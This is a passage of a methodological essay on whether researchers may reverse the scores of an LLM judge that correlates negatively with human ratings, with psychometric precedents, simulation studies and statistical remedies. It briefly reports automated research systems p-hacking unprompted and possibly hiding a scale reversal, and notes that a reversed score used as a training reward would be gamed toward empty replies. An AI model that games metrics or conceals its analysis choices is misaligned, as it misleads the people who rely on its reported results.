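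The comparison with brain imaging has limits. Choosing between two directions for a single judge score inflates the correlation much less than choosing among the thousands of small volumes in a brain scan. A ten-criterion composite falls somewhere in between, with 1,024 combinations of directions.

### Reversals that users didn't notice

A second precedent is psych, a psychology package for the statistical software R. It has a function that computes Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. Questions that point in the opposite direction from the rest lower alpha, so the function can look for them and reverse their scores.

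Earlier versions did this by default and printed a warning. R Documentation's *Find two estimates of reliability* gives the reason for the change: some users complained that it was too easy to compute alpha without realizing that the function had reversed some items. The default is now to leave the items as they are and warn that some may need reversing. (A note further down the same page still describes the old default.)

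The function finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their variation as possible, and reverses the items with a negative weight. This makes the items agree with one another, without using human ratings or any other outside standard. Reversing a judge's scores makes them agree with human ratings instead, but in both cases the data determine the direction and the main reported number improves as a result.

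R Documentation also includes an example in which the items measure two independent things but alpha is still reasonable. When the function reverses items automatically in that example, the median correlation between items is much lower than the average, a correct sign that a single scale is the wrong model. A user who looked only at alpha would miss that sign.

Even dropping one question can make a scale change from sample to sample. Rubin (2017), discussing *the garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who decides whether to keep an item by its effect on alpha in the current sample. The item would be kept in some samples and dropped in others. Gelman and Loken found something similar in a paper on men's upper-body strength and their attitudes to redistribution. In the American sample, the result became significant after the researchers removed two unreliable items. Gelman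 and Loken say that this decision may make perfect sense, but that it clearly depended on the data.

The users' complaint about psych is narrower than Cureton's. It concerns disclosure, so a researcher can answer it by reporting the reversal. Readers can then discount the result, but to judge by how much, they need to know how many directions, prompts and metrics the researcher was prepared to change.

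### Evidence from language models

This kind of flexibility takes little effort with a language model. A researcher can change an LLM judge's prompt and have new scores the same afternoon, while a psychologist who wants to try another measure has to go back to the participants. LLM hacking is the usual name for wrong conclusions that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings. The term covers honest choices as well as deliberate ones, and the error can be a false positive, a missed effect, an exaggerated effect or an effect with the wrong sign.

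The best evidence on how much these choices affect agreement with people comes from silicon samples, which are survey answers that a language model gives in the role of particular people. As with an LLM judge, the researcher compares the model's numbers with human ones and has similar settings to choose from. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 66 configurations on a well-known published example. The configurations combined four models, several temperatures (how random the output is) or levels of reasoning effort, three prompt styles and two amounts of background information about each person.

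The human data were 500 people's answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies survey. For each configuration, Cummins measured how strongly each pair of survey items was associated in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two lists. The correlation in the original study was 0.72. Among the 53 configurations with enough usable answers, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The other 13 had too few because the models refused to predict people's gender, age or race. Without those three items, all 66 had enough, and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

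Some of the 53 configurations produced complete answers for very few people, in one case only six. But even among those with at least 100 people, results ranged from 0.23 to 0.78. A researcher could have picked almost any of these configurations in good faith, and been pleased or disappointed depending on the choice.

All of those correlations are positive, so nobody would have been tempted to reverse the scores. In Cummins's other study, some correlations were negative. That study used 252 configurations to predict 85 people's answers on two psychological scales, one on the belief that the world is just and one on gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. For each configuration, Cummins checked whether people with higher predicted scores also had higher actual scores. The rank correlations ran from −0.24 to 0.40 on the first scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the second.

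On the gut-feelings scale, the strongest correlation was negative. A researcher who allowed reversals could have flipped the scores from the worst of the 233 usable configurations and reported a correlation of 0.29, higher than that of any configuration Cummins tested. The flipped scores would probably have been worthless. With 85 people, the correlation of an uninformative configuration has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an extreme of −0.29 is not surprising among 233 configurations, even though they were not independent.

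Cummins also found little sign that any one configuration works well in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a high temperature and with full background information did best on the election survey but ranked only at the 27th percentile on the relation between the two psychological scales. When Cummins picked the best configuration for that relation using half of the 85 people, its error rose from 0.003 on that half to 0.381 on the held-out half. This is a reason for caution with small samples in particular.

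Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested whether settings that give a favorable result with one model also do so with another. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The researchers built two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written peer reviews from 2020, when no public language model could have written them. In the other, models read what a person ate on two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The days were arbitrary, so the second should have come out lower half the time.

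Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or labeled the second day as lower at least 53% of the time. A configuration that succeeded on one model failed on the next release in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. They also preregistered a test, publicly committing to the analysis beforehand. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, six failed on the first eligible model released afterward.

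Many of the diet hacks may have been noise. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach 53 or more about 31% of the time. A configuration that succeeded by luck would therefore fail on the next model about 69% of the time, which is close to 72.7%. This makes the result more relevant to reversal, because a sign that a researcher chooses from a small human sample may also be noise.

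Thomas and colleagues add that automated research systems, which run whole studies without a person directing each step, have been found to p-hack often, without being told to. A system whose goal is to report a high correlation with human ratings could easily learn to reverse a scale, and might not disclose that it had.

The rating scale is another such choice. In the grading-scale study, Li and colleagues had models and 12 graduate students all rate 150 items on each of three scales, and found that the models agreed most closely with the students on the 0–5 scale. Their measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, falls when one group scores higher than the other, even if both put the items in the same order. Both groups could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available steps doesn't explain the difference.

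Li and colleagues rightly published the results for all three scales. A researcher who compared the scales privately and reported only the 0–5 result from the same 150 items would overstate the judge's agreement with people, though perhaps only slightly. The best scale also differed between benchmarks, each of which contributed only 25 items. Picking a separate scale for each benchmark would mean choosing based on very little data, and also allowing reversals would increase the number of possible conventions from three to six.

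### How far a two-sided test helps

Defenders of reversal can answer much of this by using a two-sided test. It counts strong correlations in both directions, so reversing the scale doesn't change the p-value, which is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the judge is uninformative. To allow for the choice of sign, the test requires a slightly stronger correlation, 0.28 with 50 ratings instead of the 0.24 for a one-sided test. An uninformative judge then passes 5% of the time, whether or not the researcher reverses its scores.

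The reply also works for several criteria if the researcher reports each one separately. With five criteria, they can run a two-sided test on each at the 1% level instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false success is then at most 5%, even with reversals allowed.

Defenders can also say that the inflation matters only for judges whose true correlation is close to zero. If the true correlation is −0.3 and there are 50 human ratings, nearly every sample gives a negative r, so the researcher would almost always choose the same sign. The choice then adds less than 0.01 to the average reported correlation. At −0.8 it adds practically nothing. Gelman and Loken themselves say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error.

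I think this reply succeeds for a single judge with one prompt, one criterion and a strong negative correlation, so researcher degrees of freedom are a poor reason to forbid the reversal in that case.

The sample of human ratings has to be large, though. In the interview study, a researcher could use only the 60 interpretations that people rated to choose a direction, no matter how many the judge scored.

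The reply fails when the researcher combines several chosen directions into one score. The ten noise criteria in the earlier composite have 1,024 possible combinations of directions, but a two-sided test on the composite allows for only two of them, the one the researcher chose and its exact opposite. With 30 human ratings, the two-sided threshold is a correlation of 0.36, while the composite's correlation averages 0.43. The composite would pass the test roughly three-quarters of the time, although it contains no information.

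Choosing among prompts and models also makes a false success more likely. Suppose a researcher tries five prompts, all useless and independent of one another, and reports the best. With one-sided tests and free reversal, the chance of a false success is 41%. Two-sided tests lower it to 23% by removing the effect of the reversals, but the effect of the five tries remains.

A researcher can correct for all of these choices together by randomly shuffling the human ratings across items many times and rerunning the whole procedure each time, including every choice of sign, prompt and metric. For the ten noise criteria, the shuffled ratings would also give about 0.43 on average, so the original 0.43 would be unremarkable. But this works only if the researcher can write down the whole procedure. Gelman and Loken consider this the hard part, because people don't notice the choices they would have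 made with different data.

Gelman and Loken also consider a researcher who admits that other data would have led to a different analysis, but answers that researchers should report what they found. They have some sympathy for this, but point out that the p-value then loses its meaning. A researcher could reasonably report that an LLM judge's scores correlated at −0.35 with 40 human ratings and suggest why, and others may want to follow that up. Reporting +0.35 as evidence that the reversed judge agrees with people is a stronger claim, and the same 40 ratings can't support it because the researcher has already used them to choose the sign.

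## The case that a negative correlation shows the judge measures something else

New human ratings could show whether a correlation of −0.35 was a fluke, but not what the judge was scoring. If a judge asked to score helpfulness has a correlation of −0.6 with human ratings in three separate samples of several hundred answers, chance can't plausibly explain it, and the researcher had no real choice of sign. Critics can still object that the judge is probably scoring something else, since its scores fall as helpfulness rises, and that subtracting those scores from 6 won't turn them into a measure of helpfulness.

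### What a score is a score of

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) draws the distinction behind this objection. An investigator who only wants to predict an outcome, called the criterion, can give people a test, measure the outcome and compute the correlation. An employer can use a block-handling test this way without caring whether workers can handle blocks. Construct validity, by contrast, is whether a test measures the quality people take it to measure. It matters most for qualities that nobody can measure directly, like anxiety or, for an LLM judge, helpfulness.

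In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without knowing what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. Perhaps X measures academic aspiration, in which case a threat to the students' finances should produce different results. Aspiration becomes an unlikely explanation if further studies find that X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

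The prompt initially defines what a judge's scores mean. If it defines 5 as the most helpful, the scores should rise with human ratings of helpfulness, and a correlation of −0.6 contradicts that prediction. A researcher who reverses the scale keeps the label "helpfulness" and counts the failed prediction as a success. Cronbach and Meehl write that "rationalization is not construct validation". They allow investigators to revise a theory that doesn't fit the observations, but only if the revised theory makes predictions that others can check.

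A negative correlation is stronger evidence than a positive one that the judge is measuring something other than helpfulness. Defenders of reversing the scores can point out that a positive correlation doesn't prove the judge is scoring helpfulness either, since a judge at +0.6 might be scoring length in a sample where people happened to like long answers. But a correlation of +0.6 is at least consistent with the prompt, while −0.6 conflicts with it. The researcher then needs to explain how a model could recognize helpfulness well enough to rank answers by it and yet rank them backwards. Swapped labels would explain it, but without evidence of something like that, it is more likely that the judge is scoring another quality.

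### A length score under another name

Suppose a judge is meant to rate helpfulness but gives higher scores to longer answers. A researcher tests it on two sets of questions. In the first, customers ask for a shop's opening hours, and people prefer brief answers. In the second, beginners ask how to set up a home network, and people prefer long ones. The ratings below are invented.

| Length of answer | Judge | Judge reversed | Human, opening hours | Human, home network |
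|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 words | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 400 words | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Correlation with judge | | | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Correlation with reversed judge | | | +0.90 | −0.90 |

A researcher with human ratings only for the opening-hours answers would reverse the scale and report a correlation of +0.90, with an average error of 0.4 points. On the home-network answers, the reversed judge is off by 2.4 points on average and gives its top score to a 20-word answer that people rated 1. The original judge favored longer answers in both sets, but people preferred shorter answers about opening hours and longer ones about home networks. Collecting a thousand more ratings of opening-hours answers would only make the researcher more confident in the reversal.

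Word counts cost nothing, so the researcher can check for this. Let h be the human ratings, s the judge's scores and w the word counts. The partial correlation between h and s is the correlation that remains after removing the part of each that word count predicts:

(r_hs − r_hw × r_sw) ÷ √[(1 − r_hw²)(1 − r_sw²)]

Suppose the human ratings correlate at −0.6 with the judge's scores and at −0.7 with word count, and the judge's scores correlate at +0.9 with word count. The partial correlation between the ratings and the scores, controlling for word count, is then about +0.10. Length accounts for the whole negative relation, and the researcher could predict the human ratings better from word counts than from the judge's scores.

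Reversal is worse when the judge is partly right. Suppose accuracy and length are uncorrelated across the answers, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is 0.5 × accuracy + 0.87 × length, and the human rating is 0.5 × accuracy − 0.87 × length. Both increase with accuracy, but longer answers get higher scores from the judge and lower ratings from humans. The correlation between the two is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Reversing the judge's scores raises their correlation with the human ratings to +0.5, but lowers their correlation with accuracy from +0.5 to −0.5. If two answers are equally long, the less accurate one always gets the higher reversed score.

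In this example, subtracting 1.74 × length from the judge's original score works better than reversing the score, because the result matches the human ratings exactly. Real data would be noisier, but a researcher who reversed the judge's scores without looking at length would miss this correction.

A more direct check is to edit the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that preserves the construct and to change after a small edit that alters it. The judges they tested did much better on the first requirement (invariance) than on the second (sensitivity). Among those with invariance of at least 0.90, invariance was 0.945 but sensitivity was only 0.319. Reversing the scores can't improve either number, because it doesn't affect whether a verdict changes after an edit.

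### Whether a reversed scale is a mirror image

A researcher who reports 6 − s as a score for the opposite quality assumes that the judge would have given the same score if asked about that quality. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from three studies in which language models answered questionnaires rather than judging outputs.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) separates a respondent's trait, θ, from their response bias, b, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the question. On a 1–5 scale, ignoring noise, the answer to an ordinary question is θ + b. The answer to a reverse-keyed question is 6 − θ + b, because the trait changes direction but the bias does not. Reversing the ordinary answer by subtracting it from 6 gives 6 − θ − b, which differs from the answer to the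 reverse-keyed question by 2b. With θ = 2 and b = 1, the ordinary answer is 3 and subtracting it from 6 also gives 3, but the respondent would answer the reverse-keyed question with a 5.

To find out which of the two dominates, Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Neuroticism, for example, has forward items like "I worry about things" and reverse items like "I keep my cool". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. Across five traits, the correlations between average answers to the two kinds ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every item didn't change any of the signs. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16%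 of the variation between people.

Larger open models had only slightly less bias than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but still more than the average person. Flipping the order of the answer options for every question didn't solve the problem either.

The second study, *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), gave models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with answers numbered 0 to 3, where higher numbers normally mean more depression. The study then inverted the order and numbering of the answers, so that higher numbers meant less depression, and converted the models' answers back to the original scale. A respondent who paid attention only to the content would get the same total both times. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's totals fell far enough to put them in a different severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly. A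 preference for higher numbers or later options would explain the two falls but not Qwen's rise.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, flipped the answer scales of questions from the World Values Survey. After they converted the answers back, the averages still differed by about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale, which would be 0.8 points on a 1–5 scale. They used Phi-3-mini, a small, old model, and suggest that its size may partly explain the large effect. For their main analysis, they used the original order for half the samples and the flipped order for the other half. In Meyer and colleagues' model, this would cancel the bias, because b enters one half with a plus sign and the other with a minus.

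These results don't transfer directly to judges. Meyer and colleagues extend their advice to models used as raters, but they measured differences between models, while a researcher validating a judge looks at differences between texts rated by one model. If the judge's response bias is the same for every text, it adds a constant to all the scores, which doesn't change their correlation with human ratings and so can't make it negative. The bias doesn't change the order of the reversed scores either, but it does make their level unreliable, which matters for agreement, cut-offs and composites.

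Two studies from October 2026 are closer to LLM judging because they had models rate texts. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers, moved scores by about 0.10 on a 0–1 scale. It also moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds, and 29–40% for toxicity, depending on the feature. A detailed rubric made almost no difference.

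*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity with human ratings. The judges' averages were only 0.11 points away from the human averages on a 1–7 scale, although changing the scale alone could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a general suspicion that judges don't measure what researchers ask for, at least for qualities as familiar as sentiment and toxicity.

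Both studies found that judges overrated toxicity on scales centered on zero, by an average of 0.31 points in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. Both teams think the models treated 0 as neutral or not toxic instead of as the midpoint between the least and most toxic. Neither study reversed a scale, but this problem affects reversal too. On a −3 to 3 scale, reversal turns s into −s. If a judge gives harmless texts a 0 and the worst ones a 3, the reversed "safety" scores run from −3 to 0, and a harmless text appears to be only moderately safe.

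A direct test would be to ask the judge the opposite question about the same items. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures this for comparisons with negation invariance, the share of pairs for which a model reverses its judgment when the relation in the question is reversed. A judge that always does so scores 1. The judges in the study of Goal-Reversed Prompting would score lower, because some of their conclusions changed when the prompt asked for the worse answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, which tests something different because 5 keeps its meaning.

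### Judges that depart from their rubrics

A judge may not follow its rubric, even a detailed one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark with 500 difficult user queries. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, allowing for curved relations and interactions. If the verdict follows from the criteria, the regression should explain nearly all of its variance.

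| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Some of this variance may come from judges following their instructions. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand, so a judge could give correctness more weight in a math question than in a request for a poem. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would miss that. This seems unlikely to account for 90%, though. The study covers only one benchmark and four judges, all now old.

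Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between them. A researcher who reverses a "conciseness" score from such a judge may be reversing the judge's general approval of the answer.

Even the position of a criterion in the prompt can affect its score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once, and found that a criterion's score depended on its position in 58 of 60 tests. These effects can be statistically significant but small. Still, a researcher who validates "coherence" as the first of six criteria and later moves it to last has changed the measurement, and its correlation with human ratings may not keep the same sign.

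### When the human ratings are at fault

So far the objection has treated the human ratings as correct, but Cronbach and Meehl warn against assuming this. They write that when two tests of the same construct don't correlate as expected, the correlation can't show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct.

They give the example of a psychiatrist who rates patients for compulsive rigidity. One patient seems easygoing but leans over to straighten a desk blotter, which inclines the psychiatrist to rate him "rigid". A psychologist who validates a test against such ratings is comparing one imperfect sample of behavior with another. Human ratings of model outputs can be just as unreliable. Raters in a hurry may reward confident, fluent answers, while a judge that has the correct answer in its prompt marks them down for errors. The judge's accuracy would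 then produce the negative correlation, and reversing its scores would make them wrong.

The negative correlation alone is not enough to conclude that the judge measures something else. Cronbach and Meehl note that early intelligence tests gained acceptance because their results agreed with teachers' judgments, and that the Binet scale would have been discarded if its results had not. Psychologists began to ask what had distorted a teacher's opinion, when it disagreed with a test, only after other evidence supported the tests. A new judge whose scores correlate with human ratings at −0.6 has no such evidence behind it. Items with known answers could provide some, since both people and the judge can be scored against them.

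There may also be no single correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater could reasonably defend more than one rating, because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. This "rating indeterminacy" differs from ordinary disagreement because even one rater may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" correct. Most studies nevertheless make raters pick one option (forced choice). Raters can instead mark every option they consider reasonable, producing what the paper calls a response set.

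Forced choice can produce a negative correlation between a person and a judge who understand the items in the same way. For example, both might think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible labels for each of ten comments, five sarcastic and five quoting a slur to condemn it. Forced to choose, the person calls the sarcastic comments toxic and the quotations not toxic, while the judge does the opposite. Their correlation is −1, although their response sets would be identical if they could select every label they found defensible. Reversing the judge's scores produces perfect agreement on these ten comments, but it also reverses the judge's label on every clear case, including the threats and thank-you notes that both had labeled correctly.

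Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when several ratings are reasonable. If half the raters call a comment toxic, the raters may firmly disagree, or they may all consider both labels reasonable and pick one at random. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, removes the ambiguity.

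In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight models, the judges that ranked highest by forced-choice agreement were sometimes poor choices. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that measure and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small ranked first by agreement with human decisions based on response sets, and Claude did 30% worse. The existing datasets had no human response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed them under a range of assumptions about how people resolve unclear cases, and the size of the reversal depends on those assumptions. They studied which judge a researcher would select and did not look for negative correlations.

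Their remedy is practical for a small validation sample. Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect response sets for some of the same items. In the experiments, having both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having complete information. The method only covers scales with separate options, so it would work for 1–5 ratings but not for a continuous score from 0 to 100.

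### Prediction without a construct

Defenders of reversal can reply that they don't need a construct. Cronbach and Meehl accept that test X could predict sweating without anyone knowing what the test measures. Similarly, a reversed length score can predict human ratings of opening-hours answers, and a researcher who wants only those predictions has no reason to care why the score works.

The reply is sound for a researcher who wants to fill in missing ratings. In the interview study, for example, people rated only a small sample of what the judge scored. If such a sample is random and large enough, the relation between the judge's scores and the human ratings should hold approximately for the rest of the batch, whatever the judge is measuring. Researchers can use that relation to estimate the average human rating or to decide which items people should check first. But they should call the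 result a predicted human rating, not a helpfulness score. They should also check whether word count predicts the ratings equally well, because if it does, they don't need the judge.

Even for prediction, reversal is not always the best use of a judge with a negative correlation. Cronbach and Meehl mention suppressor variables, which improve a composite by canceling something irrelevant in its other parts. If one judge recognizes helpfulness but overrates long answers, and a second judge scores mainly length, subtracting some of the second judge's score from the first could improve the prediction. This gives the second judge a negative weight without implying that its reversed score measures helpfulness.

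Even if a reversed score predicts past human ratings, it may not be valid for comparing new systems. If a company replaces its chatbot with one that gives shorter answers, a reversed length score will rise even if customers now get less help. The old human ratings can't rule this out because they cover only the old chatbot's answers. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about a counselor who uses an anxiety test to forecast behavior in new situations, where nobody has measured the test's correlation with anything. The counselor has to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general, so it matters whether the test measures anxiety.

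The reversed score causes even more trouble as a training reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises it. With the judge in the length example, the model would learn to write shorter and shorter answers, and an empty reply would eventually get a 5.

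## The conditional view: reverse only under a rule the result cannot change

Under the conditional view, a judge's scores can be informative when reversed, but the complaint about researcher degrees of freedom is also valid. Researchers may therefore reverse a score only if the result they report did not influence the choice of direction, or if the margin of error accounts for that influence.

Researchers can meet this condition in three ways. They can write down the direction of every score before they have any human ratings. They can choose the direction using some of the ratings and report results from the rest. Or they can use an estimator that estimates how judge and human scores are related and includes the uncertainty of that relation in its margin of error. None of these methods shows what the judge is measuring, which may still be length even if the reversal was preregistered.

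### Fixing the direction in a written protocol

For each score, the researcher records in the protocol the construct, the lowest and highest possible values, which end is good, and the formula for the reported number. An entry might read "Harmfulness, 1 to 5, 5 is most harmful, reported as 6 − s", where s is the judge's score. The direction comes from the wording of the prompt, so the researcher can write the entry before running anything. The protocol also needs to include the other scoring rules. For example, if unreadable replies should count as bad, they need to be assigned the bad end of the reported scale, after any reversal.

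A careful researcher specifies in the protocol what they will do if a correlation comes out negative. They might commit to checking the script and the score table and correcting any mismatch with the rubric. If they find no mismatch, they would report the negative correlation and leave the score out of the main analysis. Committing to the same check for a positive correlation adds about an hour of work and keeps negative results from getting more scrutiny than positive ones.

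Thomas and colleagues offer a template for studies that use language models, based on the form at AsPredicted, a website where researchers register their plans. Researchers use the template to record the exact prompts and settings, a definition of a valid reply, a rule for invalid ones, and any normalization of the model's outputs, including when they apply it. Reversal is one such normalization. Thomas and colleagues used it in their own diet task, where they showed the two days in random order and inverted the model's answer whenever the later day came first, regardless of what the answer was.

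Under a protocol like this, a judge whose scores have a correlation of −0.87 with human ratings fails unless someone finds a coding error, even if its reversed scores might be informative. A researcher who wants the option of using such a judge needs a rule that depends on data.

### Splitting the human ratings

Suppose people have rated 100 randomly chosen items. The researcher can use 40 of the ratings to choose the sign and the other 60 to report the correlation:

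1. Before computing any correlation, draw the 40 at random and record the random seed.
2. Compute r on the 40. Reverse the scores if r is below −0.3, keep them as they are if it is above +0.3, and drop the judge if it is in between.
3. Apply that decision to the 60 and report their correlation, whatever it is.

The 60 ratings were not used to choose the direction, so an uninformative judge that reaches the third step passes a one-sided 5% test 5% of the time. Without the split, choosing the sign after seeing the same ratings would double that rate. With 40 ratings, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.3 only about 6% of the time, so about 0.3% of uninformative judges pass both steps. A judge with a true correlation of −0.6 passes the second step, and is reversed, about 99% of the time.

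Using 60 ratings instead of 100 makes the estimated correlation less precise. For a correlation near zero, the standard error rises from about 0.10 to 0.13, so the judge needs a correlation of 0.21 instead of 0.17 to pass the one-sided test.

The rule only works if the researcher follows it even when the result is unwelcome. If the reversed scores correlate at −0.1 with the 60 held-out ratings, the researcher should report −0.1. Reversing again, or drawing another 40 and starting over, would use the 60 ratings to choose the sign. Related items should also stay on the same side of the split. If the 100 items are ten answers to each of ten questions, the researcher should keep all ten answers to a question together. Otherwise, a quirk of one question will appear on both sides, and the held-out ratings will seem to confirm a pattern that comes only from that question.

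Cross-fitting uses every rating both to choose the sign and to estimate the correlation. The researcher divides the 100 ratings into, say, five groups of 20. For each group, the researcher chooses the sign using the other 80 ratings, applies it to the judge's scores for the 20, and computes their correlation with the human ratings. The researcher then reports the average of the five correlations. No rating affects the sign used for its own group, and for an uninformative judge the average is zero over many samples. If the sign differs between groups, the direction is unstable, and there is no single reversed scale to report.

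An ordinary significance test on the cross-fitted average brings back most of the original problem. Suppose there are two halves, and the sign of the correlation in each determines whether the judge's scores in the other are reversed. If both correlations happen to be negative, both halves are reversed and both come out positive. With large halves, an uninformative judge passes the one-sided 5% test 9.5% of the time, hardly better than the 10% with no split at all. The shuffling test described earlier gives a correct answer if it repeats the whole procedure, including the division into groups. For a single sign, though, the plain 40/60 split is easier to explain and harder to get wrong.

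### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Many evaluations report only the share of answers that a judge passes. The researcher then doesn't have to decide whether to reverse the judge, because correcting that share for the judge's error rates gives the same result either way.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge passes good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity and bad ones at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

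observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The bad judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.3. Suppose it passes 35% of a large batch. The formula gives (0.35 + 0.3 − 1) ÷ (0.2 + 0.3 − 1) = −0.35 ÷ −0.5 = 0.70, so 70% of the answers are good. Swapping every verdict would give a pass rate of 65%, which is closer than 35% but still wrong, because the reversed judge makes errors too. The reversed judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, so the formula again gives (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.70.

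The denominator causes trouble when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. Such a judge passes good and bad answers at nearly the same rate, so its pass rate says almost nothing about how many are good. Suppose the true share is 70%, the sensitivity is 0.50 and the specificity is 0.45. The judge passes 51.5% of answers. The researcher knows the sensitivity but has to estimate the specificity from 100 answers that people rated as bad:

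| Bad answers the judge fails, out of 100 | Sensitivity + specificity | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 47 | 0.97 | 50% |
| 49 | 0.99 | −50% |
| 52 | 1.02 | 175% |

The count in the first column has a standard deviation of about five, so any of these rows could easily occur by chance. In the last row the sum has crossed 1, so under the formula the judge's scores now count as running in the right direction.

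Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows the same thing. It divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which multiplies the variance by 4 when sensitivity and specificity sum to 0.5 and by 400 when they sum to 0.95. Their confidence interval therefore widens sharply, as it should, when the sum nears 1 and the sign of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) becomes doubtful. However, the approximation behind the interval breaks down if the true sum could plausibly be 1.

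Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1. The algebra works for any sum other than 1, and the variance formula gives the same value for a judge and its reverse because it squares the denominator. The correction therefore extends to a judge that is reliably wrong, but Lee and colleagues do not make this extension themselves, and their guarantee about bias covers only judges above chance. That guarantee also requires more human ratings for weaker judges. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the required number is proportional to 2q ÷ (2q − 1)², which is about 40 times larger at q = 0.55 than at q = 0.9.

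Even when the corrected estimate is valid, using human ratings directly may be more precise. With 50 good and 50 bad rated answers and unlimited verdicts, the 0.2/0.3 judge gives an estimate of 70% with a standard error of about 9 points. Rating 100 random answers and counting the good ones gives a standard error of under 5 points. Lee and colleagues find that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human ratings used directly. They report in a conference poster that none of the judges they measured on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough to do so.

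Unlike its rivals, the method stays unbiased when the share of good answers in the new batch differs from that in the rated sample, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A judge that really scores length breaks that condition, because the rate at which it passes good answers depends on how long they are. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then averaging. This works for any nuisance variable, as long as the researcher thinks of it and has enough human ratings to estimate error rates for each group.

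### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference does a similar job for numerical scores. It starts from the average of the human ratings and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of which items people happened to rate. In the version that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, propose, the estimate of the average human rating is

human mean + λ × (judge mean on unrated items − judge mean on rated items)

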